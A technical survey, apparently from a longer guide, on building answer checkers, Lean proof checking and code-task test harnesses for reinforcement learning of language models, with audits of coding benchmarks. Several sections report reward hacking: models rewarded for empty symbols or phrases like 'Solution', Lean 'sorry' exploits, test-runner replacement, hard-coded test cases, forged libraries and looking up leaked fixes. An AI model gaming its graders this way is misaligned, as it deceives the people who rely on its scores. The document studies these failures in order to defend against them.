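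The paper, which its authors have since revised, reports precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Recall is another name for the true positive rate. For answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open model at the time, precision was about 99% or higher with all three checkers they tried. Recall varied more:

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
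|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

The paper's headline average recall of 86% is for the VERL checker, which mostly compares text and can't interpret LaTeX. Checkers with better rules wrongly reject half as many correct answers. On WebInstruct-Verified, which includes physics and finance, even the best of the three checkers had a recall of only 58%.

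Recall also fell as the answering model got stronger. With Math-Verify, recall averaged 92% for two models that reason at length and was higher for weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving more complex problems, whose answers are harder to compare. A checker that works well at the start of training may therefore reject more right answers later. The high precision may also drop on hard tasks, where right answers are rare.

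Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each problem in the Big-Math collection four times, and kept only the 226,000 answers that another common checker, Prime Verifier, had marked wrong. Two language models then judged these answers independently and agreed that 38.5% were correct. People reviewed 200 of these and disagreed with the models on only one.

That 38.5% is the share of the checker's rejections that were mistakes. The false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejected. If a checker correctly accepted 600 of 1,000 answers and rejected the other 400, 38.5% of them by mistake, it would have rejected 154 of 754 right answers, or about 20%. The 38.5% also depends on how strictly answers are judged, since Xu and colleagues count 85.71 as correct when the key is 600/7, and a stricter teacher might not.

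In their measurements from early in training, Prime Verifier marked every rollout in the group wrong for 50% of the tasks, while the language models did so for only 35%. Prime Verifier's mistakes had therefore removed the training signal from about 15% of the tasks.

### Sending the rejections to a model

Rules rarely accept wrong answers, so in a hybrid design a team can trust the acceptances and re-examine only the rejections. In Huang and colleagues' version, Math-Verify checks every answer first, and a small language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, then compares each rejected answer with the key. The model checks far fewer answers than it would on its own, and it can't overturn a correct acceptance.

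A hybrid can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it reduces false negatives but adds false positives. In the static tests, 70% of the rejected answers that this small model accepted on DeepScaleR were correct. On the harder Skywork-OR1 problems only 52% were, so nearly half of its extra rewards would have gone to wrong answers.

The trade was still worthwhile in training. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with GRPO, and its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0% with rules alone and 57.3% with the hybrid. Training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where the score rose from 15.3% to 20.4%. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so luck may account for part of the difference. On WebInstruct-Verified, where rules miss more, a hybrid gained 3.6 points on a test of difficult science questions.

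TinyV is a second stage that needs less computation. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 labelled answers to reply "True" or "False" without writing out its reasoning. Using it added only 6% overhead to training. Two models trained with it gained an average of 2.6 and 2.8 points over four benchmarks, but most of that gain came from HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are hard to check. Without that benchmark, the average gains shrink to 0.2 and 1.6 points. The true gains may be a little larger, because a rule-based checker scored the other three benchmarks and could have missed some right answers. A second stage seems to help most with answers that rules handle badly.

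### A more accurate verifier that did worse in training

The small model in the hybrid still missed about half of the wrongly rejected answers, so Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. On the static test, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

They then used it as part of the reward. At each checkpoint, they also had GPT-4o judge the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 training problems, which gave them a more trustworthy reward for comparison. The two rewards stayed close for about 450 iterations. After that, the training reward rose sharply, and GPT-4o's reward later fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to earn rewards by answering with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with a long string of gibberish.

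The best checkpoint from this run averaged 55.6%, barely better than rules alone, and accuracy later collapsed. On Skywork-OR1, the model trained with the fine-tuned verifier scored 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for rules. On the science collection, the model ended up slightly worse than before training. The paper's most important result is that a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't show how it will behave once a model is trained to maximize its rewards.

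Huang and colleagues then attacked a range of verifiers with 471 problems and 13 kinds of fake answer. The table compares four second-stage models on the static test, on one kind of attack (empty symbols) and in training on DeepScaleR.

| Second-stage model | Recall on rejected answers | Empty symbols accepted | AIME 2024 after training | Exploited in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rules only) | – | – | 15.3% | No |
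| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 49% | 23.6% | 20.4% | No |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 62% | 29.5% | 17.8% | Yes |
| general-verifier | 86% | 5.9% | 18.4% | No |
| xVerify-3B | 78% | 0.2% | 21.7% | No |

xVerify-3B is a *discriminative* verifier, which gives its verdict directly. The others are *generative* and write out some reasoning first. xVerify-3B resisted nearly all the attacks, and in training its rewards never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.004 on average. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. A fake answer can steer the reasoning of a generative verifier before it reaches a verdict, and a model that has learned only to separate right from wrong may be better at ignoring irrelevant text.

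Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative verifiers on this basis, which is sensible but rests on a single training run with one of them. Two generative verifiers also were not exploited during training, although both had accepted fake answers in the direct attacks. For one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they suspect that the model being trained was too weak to exploit it.

### Empty phrases that earn a reward

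Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem with a much larger verifier in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were using Qwen2.5-72B to compare answers with a reference during training when the answers suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model being trained was now writing only opening phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and Qwen2.5-72B kept accepting them.

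The researchers collected ten of these phrases and symbols and submitted them as answers to problems from five benchmarks. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 12.4% and o1 6.0%. Some judges accepted even a blank space, as Claude 4 did on 57.7% of problems from the MATH collection. Having the judge reason at length and vote over five attempts didn't reliably lower these rates, and it raised the rate for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 12.6% to 40.4%.

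Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked much better in mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate on grade-school problems fell from 87.6% to zero. This probably explains why the same model accepted only 0.4% of empty symbols in Huang and colleagues' tests, where the prompt for untrained verifiers left out the question and included an instruction to reject nonsense. Their fine-tuned verifier was given the question, so the fine-tuning may not be the only reason it failed. But some answers can't be judged without the question, and on general reasoning questions, removing it lowered Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

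Zhao and colleagues' other remedy was to train the judge on examples of empty answers. They generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on these and 160,000 ordinary examples accepted about 0.1% of the empty phrases, none of which had appeared in its training. It still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their verifier on ordinary attempts at problems, which may be why fine-tuning made it easier to fool. However, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that nobody has yet used the improved judge as a reward in training.

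Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that stronger verifiers have brought only small gains in training. xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify on a static test, but in one study it improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Some of the 2026 work therefore combines rules with models instead of replacing one with the other. AutoVerifier collects a verifier's recurring mistakes and turns each lesson into code or an instruction, after replaying earlier cases to check that the change causes no new errors. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes a simpler safeguard, a rule that marks all empty answers wrong. In tests on constructed answers to MATH and AIME problems, the paper's model grader made three mistakes, all of them accepting empty answers, which this rule prevents.

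### Checking proofs with Lean

Comparing final answers also fails to detect when a model reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. A formal proof checker examines the reasoning itself. Most of this work uses Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) illustrates Lean with the theorem that if a = b, then b = a. The model sees the assumption and the goal, and writes commands called tactics that transform the goal until nothing is left to prove. Lean turns the tactics into a complete proof, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement.

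Lean can check a proof without an answer key, and an opening phrase alone can't make a proof pass. Lean also reports where a proof first fails. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses this information to reward individual steps as well as finished proofs.

To grade a short answer by formal proof, someone has to combine the question and the answer into a statement, such as "the sum of the first 20 odd numbers is 400", and a prover then has to find a proof. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that did this without answer keys, using the most common answer in each group of rollouts for training only if Lean could confirm it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40% on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% for training with the true answers. *RePro* (2026) uses Lean to check a benchmark's answer key, keeping only problems whose answers it can prove. Errors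 in answer keys are hard to correct by other means, so this may be one of the most useful applications of formal proof. But an answer may be right even if the prover fails to find a proof.

The software around the kernel can also have loopholes. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands for a missing proof, and it normally warns the user when a proof contains one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions that suppressed this warning, so unfinished proofs appeared to pass. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) lists nine ways a model trained with Lean's verdicts as its main reward cheated with code that compiled. The model's developers now check that the theorem in each submission is still the one they set.

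### What a proof checker can't check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't tell whether that statement says what the original problem meant.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. This means the set contains a point x where the function is at least as large as at every other point. A correct Lean translation must state that the set isn't empty, since an empty set has no such point. Two faulty translations also compile. One omits this condition, which makes the statement false, so no model could earn the reward for proving it. The other swaps the order of the quantifiers and says that for each point y there is some x where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, because x can be y itself, so a model would earn the reward without proving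 the theorem.

Some of Lean's conventions cause similar trouble. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula that looks right on paper can therefore mean something else in Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, but only 398 came with a formal proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the theorem. Many of the rest may be harmless, and a problem that appears in several versions can be counted more than once. Automatic checks also can't find every mistranslation.

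A language model that translates a student's proof for grading can correct the student's mistakes, leading the grader to give credit for wrong steps. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts found that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and Lean couldn't compile the step. The system kept revising its translation until it compiled, which corrected the student's mistake.

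If a problem already has a trusted formal version, one can check a new translation by trying to prove that each implies the other. *SemantEq* (2026) does this but has to restrict which proofs count, because any two true theorems trivially imply each other. Most new problems have no trusted version, so someone has to read the translation, and even experts may not settle whether it is faithful. In *Fyan* (2026), experts accepted a statement because its textbook assumes finite dimension throughout, but a stricter review rejected it because the statement itself omits that assumption.

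### Choosing a checker

Rules are enough to check whole numbers, simple fractions and multiple-choice letters. They are fast, and they are hard for a model to exploit if the comparison is exact. A team should still read a few hundred answers that its rules reject, written by the model it plans to train, because many of the rules' mistakes will come from spaces, units or poorly chosen settings. The team could avoid the remaining mistakes by keeping only questions with simple answers, but in Xu and colleagues' experiments, models trained on such questions scored 6 to 7 points lower on hard-to-check questions than models trained with the same checker on more varied ones. The two sets also differed in other ways, so the form of the answers may not explain the whole gap.

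If the rules still reject many right answers after these repairs, the team should try a hybrid next. The best current evidence favours a second-stage model that gives its verdict directly and was trained on examples that include empty answers. In mathematics, this model usually doesn't need to be given the question. The team should also have a different, stronger model judge a sample of answers throughout training, because a gap between the training reward and the stronger model's reward was the clearest sign of trouble in Huang and colleagues' runs.

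Using a model alone makes sense where rules accept almost nothing, as with answers in full sentences. The model has to check every answer, which takes more compute, and it can wrongly accept any of them. Where rules recognise even half of the right answers, applying them first saves work, though the model can still wrongly accept answers the rules rejected.

Lean is the best choice when the task is to write a proof and a careful person has already checked the formal statement. For ordinary questions with a reliable answer key, translating each one into Lean adds a source of error and requires a prover strong enough to confirm the right answers. Translation is more promising where the key is missing or doubtful, as long as someone compares a sample of the translations with the original questions.

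## Building test harnesses for code and computer tasks

Two correct fixes for the same bug may have hardly a line in common, so a program can't grade a fix by comparing it with an answer key, as it can with a short answer. Graders for software therefore run the model's code and check what it does. This works in principle for any correct design, but most coding tasks reuse tests that a developer wrote for one particular fix, and these tests often reject other correct fixes or accept wrong ones.

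### Building one task from a repository

A software project's *repository* stores its files and their history as a series of saved versions called *commits*. On GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, users report bugs as *issues*, and developers propose fixes as *pull requests*, which often include new tests. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, turned resolved issues from 12 Python projects into tasks, and many later collections copy its format.

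Suppose a small library converts text such as "1h30m" into minutes. An issue reports that "2h" gives 0 instead of 120, and a developer has since fixed this. A team can turn the fix into a task in six steps:

1. Choose a commit. The model starts from the last version before the fix. Pull requests that do only one thing are the best source, because the tests for a mixed one also cover changes that the issue doesn't describe.
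2. Freeze the dependencies. The team installs the operating system, the right version of Python and every library the project needs in a container image, from which the harness can start any number of identical copies. It also deletes the later history, which contains the fix.
3. Write the prompt. The issue is a starting point, but its author wrote it for colleagues who knew the project. The prompt has to state every behaviour that the tests will check, without explaining how to write the code.
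4. Sort the tests. The team runs all of them on the old code and again with the developer's fix.
5. Run the reference solution. The developer's fix must pass in the finished harness, and the unchanged code must fail.
6. Try other solutions. Someone writes a lazy or wrong fix, which should fail, and a correct fix with a different design, which should pass.

Step 4 has four possible outcomes for each test:

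| On the old code | With the fix | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Requires the test to start passing (here, "2h" gives 120) |
| Passes | Passes | Requires the test to keep passing (here, "1h30m" still gives 90) |
| Fails | Fails | Leaves the test out and checks whether the container lacks something |
| Passes | Fails | Investigates, because the fix may have broken something |

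During training, the harness starts a new container for each rollout. The model reads the prompt, edits files and runs commands, but it doesn't see the tests. The harness then runs the tests on the model's changes and returns 1 only if every test in both required groups passes.

The harness itself can cause grading errors. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench with 731 public tasks. For 228 of the 391 tasks that they repaired and kept, the main problem was the grading setup or the container. In some tasks, the test program started up to 128 processes for a small file and crashed before it ran any tests. In 44 runs, a model had edited a data file that the hidden tests also changed, so the harness couldn't install the tests and marked the attempt as failed. The old harness also ran the tests in the container that the model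 had just used, so a model could replace the program that runs the tests and pass without changing the source code. Dan and colleagues now save the model's changes as a *patch* (a list of added and removed lines), apply it to a clean copy and run the tests there.

Containers also take up a lot of space. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that the images for the 731 tasks came to 2.3 terabytes.

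In the repaired set, every task's reference solution passes and an empty patch always fails. Teams can automate both checks, and every collection should include them. But they show only that one correct solution earns the reward and that doing nothing doesn't. The worst defects in published collections come from skipping step 6.

### Office tasks in a simulated application

Suppose the task is to file an expense report for an €84 train ticket. The model produces no code to test, so the grader examines the state of the application after the model finishes. The harness loads a simulated expense program with a fixed set of records, and the model clicks and types or calls the program's functions. The grader checks that the database contains exactly one new report with the amount 84, the category "travel" and the status "submitted". It should also check that the other records haven't changed,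 so that a model fails if it files the report but deletes a colleague's. These two checks correspond to the two groups of tests in a coding task.

Some tasks leave nothing in the application to inspect. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of Airbnb, and the grader checks its answer. In another, the model has to build a pivot table in a copy of Excel, and the grader compares the result with a reference.

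Teams use copies of real services because they can't reset the originals between rollouts, and because a mistake on a live one could cost money or affect other people. Some companies also bar agents, and Amazon bars most of them. But a copy is only useful if it behaves like the original. A researcher at an AI laboratory told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning they let a language model write the site with little checking. This is one person's impression, and Barber and Denain give no error rates.

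These faults arise because an outsider can copy the look of a website from the screen, but not the rules behind it, such as which fields it requires or what happens when a user combines two filters. If the "submit" button in the copied expense program leaves the report as a draft, every correct rollout scores zero. If the copy accepts a report without a receipt and the real program doesn't, the model learns a procedure that will fail in the real program. One such fault can spoil a lot of training data, because a single simulated application may support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often has only one. Barber and Denain suggest that a product's own developers are best placed to build its environment, since they know its unusual cases.

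### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of all 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. OpenAI sorted the problems into four categories, which the duration library can illustrate:

| Defect | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests import a helper function called `split_units`, which the prompt doesn't mention | Rejects right solutions |
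| Underspecified prompt | The tests expect an error message for "2x", and the prompt doesn't ask for one | Rejects right solutions |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests try only "2h", so code that handles just that input passes | Accepts wrong solutions |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt asks for the text "120 minutes", but the tests expect the number 120 | Rejects right solutions |

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks after examining the prompts, the tests and earlier attempts by models. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents that had access to the repository and could run tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers examined each flagged task and formed a view before they looked at the filter's analysis. They identified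 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

The engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. The largest difference was in low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Reviewers can easily overlook this defect because a weak test produces passes rather than the failures that would lead someone to investigate an unfair test. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so both counts leave out any defective tasks the filter missed.

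### The earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified

Five months earlier, OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that it had selected in 2024 after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported serious problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, but the audit didn't cover the other 362.

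At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of them, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the prompt didn't mention. Solutions without that function failed before any test could run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the prompt didn't describe. For example, one pull request had fixed three problems in a mathematics function, and the tests checked all three even though the prompt described only one.

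OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed. An unfair test makes even a simple task hard to pass, so the audit was bound to find a high rate of unfair tests. Still, expert screening had evidently missed many of them. Collections of training tasks are larger and usually get less checking.

### Faulty tests in training data

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 training tasks from GitHub. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether each check was fair in the tests that a fix had to turn from failing to passing. When either model suspected that a check was unfair, agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. A task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected a fix that the model that wrote it considered reasonable.

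Of the 2,001 tasks judged this way, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a correct fix. About half of these involved behaviour the issue didn't ask for. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the count relies on a model's opinion of whether a fix is reasonable. When two of the researchers reviewed 45 suspect checks without knowing the verdicts, they agreed that the prompt and the repository left the required detail open in only 33.

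The faulty tests were most common in the tasks that looked hardest. Zhang and colleagues had a 9-billion-parameter model attempt each task eight times. In a sample of 512 tasks chosen for training, 74% of those the model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A team that keeps unsolved tasks because they might become learnable later will therefore keep mostly tasks with faulty tests, unless it checks the tests.

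Discarding all the unsolved tasks doesn't help much either. Most of them only waste computation, since all their rollouts get the same score and so provide no training signal. Faulty tasks that the model never solved made up 11.1% of the groups in training, but only 0.9% of the groups with a signal. Faulty tasks that it sometimes solved made up 19.5% of the groups with a signal, and a filter on pass rate keeps them.

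One such task asked the model to add a warning about an outdated kind of input. The issue didn't give the wording, but the hidden test required the exact sentence the project's developers had used. In one group of eight rollouts, all eight added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, and four others failed only because of their wording. Under GRPO, each of the two that passed got an advantage of +1.73 and each of those four got −0.58, so the update favoured guessing or remembering a sentence over fixing the issue.

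Zhang and colleagues then trained the same model on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs for each:

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with unsolved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

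Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than training on the original tasks. The researchers matched the two sets for size and difficulty, so this is good evidence that faulty tests reduce what a model learns. But three runs are too few to measure the effect precisely, and the scores from the two sets overlap on each benchmark. The experiment also used one small model and short training runs.

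### Code that passes tests but not review

A project's maintainers may not want a patch even when it passes fair tests. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch, and decided whether they would merge it into the project.

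METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%, so some of their rejections reflect differences of opinion about code that was good enough the first time. To allow for this, METR divided the merge rates for AI patches by 0.68. If a model passed the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would merge its patches on 24%, the adjusted merge rate would be about 35% and the gap would be 25 points instead of 36.

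In the study, the merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score with this adjustment and 35 points below without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests. The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human-written patches. The true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

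Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, which makes them false positives in the usual sense. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions, problems the tests weren't designed to detect. A training reward based only on tests therefore doesn't reward a model for writing maintainable code.

METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt without feedback, whereas a developer would normally revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompts could resolve many of the complaints. The maintainers also reviewed old issues without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and current models may do better.

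The maintainers found little evidence of the opposite error, in which tests reject valid work. They found it in only one of the 27 issues for which they reviewed patches that had failed the tests. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit may reflect the small sample, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, and OpenAI's choice of the tasks that were hardest for o3.

### Leaked solutions

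Scores on SWE-Bench Pro have risen higher than its defects should allow. OpenAI reports that the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Its reviews imply that about a quarter of the benchmark had tests or prompts that would make a correct solution fail, not counting tasks whose main problem was low test coverage. A model working only from the prompt and the code should therefore have levelled off near 75%, unless it could guess the missing details. However, the original fixes are public, so a model may not have to guess.

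A model can get the original fix in several ways. If the team left the repository's later history in the container, the model can find the commit that fixed the bug. If it has internet access, it can look up the pull request or download a later version of the project. The fix may also have been in its pretraining data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the reference fix or details of the prompt for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, its reasoning included information from the project's release notes about a parameter that the hidden tests required.

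The coding-tool company Cursor measured how often models look up a known fix instead of working it out, and *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) reports the results. An auditing agent read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8, without being told which had passed. It judged that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts. Across all attempts, the model had found the fix on the public web in 57% and in the repository's history in 9%. Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

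The 63% corresponds to about 400 tasks, but the score fell by only about 100. Opus 4.8 could apparently solve most of the tasks it had looked up without doing so, though it may have remembered some of the fixes. How often models look up fixes also depends on the setup. Jain notes that attempts to cheat increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for the newer Claude Opus 5 on their repaired tasks, only 5% of its runs contacted a site that hosts code.

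A leak during training inflates the model's score and also makes the model more likely to look up answers, because each successful lookup earns a reward. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning run at Poolside, which develops coding models. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% to about 64%, with no similar jump on other benchmarks. The model had been finding fixes in the repository history. The team removed the history, then found that agents also searched GitHub, web archives and package registries, where programmers download libraries.

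Removing the later history is simple and closes that route completely. Web access is harder to control. Adams and colleagues couldn't easily block GitHub because other parts of their system needed it to install software. Cursor's stricter harness still allows package registries, some of which may hold a later version of the project the model is supposed to fix. Dan and colleagues block everything except the connection to the model itself. Some models then forged the libraries they couldn't download, and these attempts passed in the model's own container but failed in the clean copy.

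A strict block also stops the model from looking things up, which is part of normal programming, and it can't remove what the model memorized in pretraining. Adams and colleagues tried telling the model not to search for solutions, which reduced the cheating but didn't end it. Jain prefers tasks from private repositories because their fixes aren't on the web, so the model can use the web freely.

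### Repairing prompts and adding tests

A team that finds an unfair test can often keep the test and repair the prompt. When a hidden test checked a behaviour that the prompt left out, Dan and colleagues added the behaviour to the prompt, and they never changed a test to match a prompt. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a fix from the new prompt, and the team kept the change only if that fix passed. In one task, the prompt required application names to be kept exactly as they were, but the test expected "Sample" where the file was called "Sample.app". No model had solved the task before the prompt was corrected, but all five systems the team tested afterwards did.

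Such repairs take time and often fail. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the flagged SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and the team still discarded 89 tasks. Zhang and colleagues used language models to rewrite prompts and succeeded in 184 of 588 attempts. A prompt can't be repaired if stating the missing detail would give away the solution, for example when a test depends on how the developer happened to write the code.

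When tests accept wrong solutions, a clearer prompt doesn't help and more tests are needed. Dan and colleagues chose to add only one check. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that after their repairs, 23 tasks in a sample of 100 from the 642 still had at least one wrong patch that passed. One patch was meant to rewrite search queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another was supposed to reject unsafe arguments but rejected only the two used in the tests. The search was for patches written to exploit the tests, so wrong patches will pass less often among ordinary attempts. A new test stopped the wrong patches in all 23 tasks.

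Language models can write such tests in large numbers. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 different patches that had passed on their audited tasks and found that at least 26% were wrong. For each wrong patch, they had a short program that gave the same output with the old code and the reference fix, but different output with the wrong patch. They turned these programs into tests and kept a test only if the reference fix and every patch not judged wrong passed it. This produced 493 tests for 143 of the 512 training tasks.

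The new tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches that appeared in training. They lowered the training reward on those tasks by about 13 points, mostly by rejecting patches that the old tests would have accepted. The model hardly learned to avoid such patches, and its scores on new tasks didn't measurably change. The extra tests may still be useful, since the benchmarks behind those scores also accept some wrong patches. Zhang and colleagues mention a concurrent project, Arctic-SWE, that reported a gain from stronger tests on 4,889 tasks, but with a single run for each comparison.

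Generated tests can also unfairly reject correct solutions. If a model writes a test by looking at the reference solution, the test may require an incidental detail of that solution. Checking the test against several independent correct fixes reduces this risk, but only for the designs those fixes use.

Mutation testing can find gaps in the tests before any model exploits them. A program makes many small changes to the reference solution, such as deleting a line or replacing "greater than" with "at least", and runs the tests on each altered version, called a mutant. If a mutant passes, it may reveal a behaviour that no test checks. Suppose the duration library also accepts days, as in "1d". If the tests still pass without the line that handles days, the team needs to add a test for days.

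Some mutants behave exactly like the original code, so someone has to separate them from real gaps in the tests. Mutants also stay close to the reference solution and may not resemble a model's mistakes, such as hard-coding a table of expected answers. More seriously, mutation testing favours strict tests. A test that requires a particular helper function will fail many mutants and so appear thorough, but it will also reject most correct fixes. Teams should therefore also check that their tests accept alternative correct solutions.

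### Tasks written for the purpose

A team can have experts write tasks and tests together instead of repairing tests from old pull requests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks, and each task took over 40 hours. Each task's writer tries to pass the tests with a wrong solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, then writes a correct solution that differs from the official one and checks that it also passes. Researchers at Cognition also solve a random selection of tasks to see whether the instructions are clear.

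Because the tasks are new, their graders can check more than how the code behaves. One check runs the model's own tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail, since a test that already passes there can't detect the bug. Another limits which files the model may change. When a solution uses unexpected function names, a language model adapts the tests or the code to match. This avoids many unfair rejections, but an adaptation that goes too far could hide a real mistake, as happened when the Lean translator in the previous section corrected students' errors.

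Cognition's evidence that this works is hard to assess. It claims an improvement of 81% over SWE-Bench Pro, which it describes in one place as a lower false positive rate and in another as fewer grading errors of both kinds. It also keeps the tasks private to prevent leaks, so most outsiders can't check them. Expert authors can still be too strict. In one task, the model had to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the task's author required consistent use of the function to pass. A maintainer might well insist on this, since a later change to the function would affect only the first line, but a model that had only the prompt might reasonably consider the job done.

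The labour required also limits how many tasks a team can produce this way. FrontierCode's 150 tasks took more than 6,000 hours. At the same rate, a collection the size of SWE-Gym would take nearly 100,000 hours, or about 50 people working full-time for a year. For now, the approach is therefore more practical for a development evaluation than for a large training set.

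## Grading open-ended work with rubrics and model judges

Teams can't grade open-ended work, such as a reply to a medical question, with an answer key or a test suite. Instead, they write a rubric listing what a good answer should contain and have a model judge check each item. The score works as a reward, but it favours answers that mention more things, and the judge has its own biases.

### From a rubric to a reward

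Suppose a user asks, "I twisted my ankle this morning and it's swollen. Do I need an X-ray?" A doctor writes five criteria and gives each a weight. A model judge then reads the question, an answer and the criteria, and marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). The table shows its marks for three answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer | Careless answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
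| Says to get an X-ray if the person can't take four steps or if pressing on the ankle bones hurts | +5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
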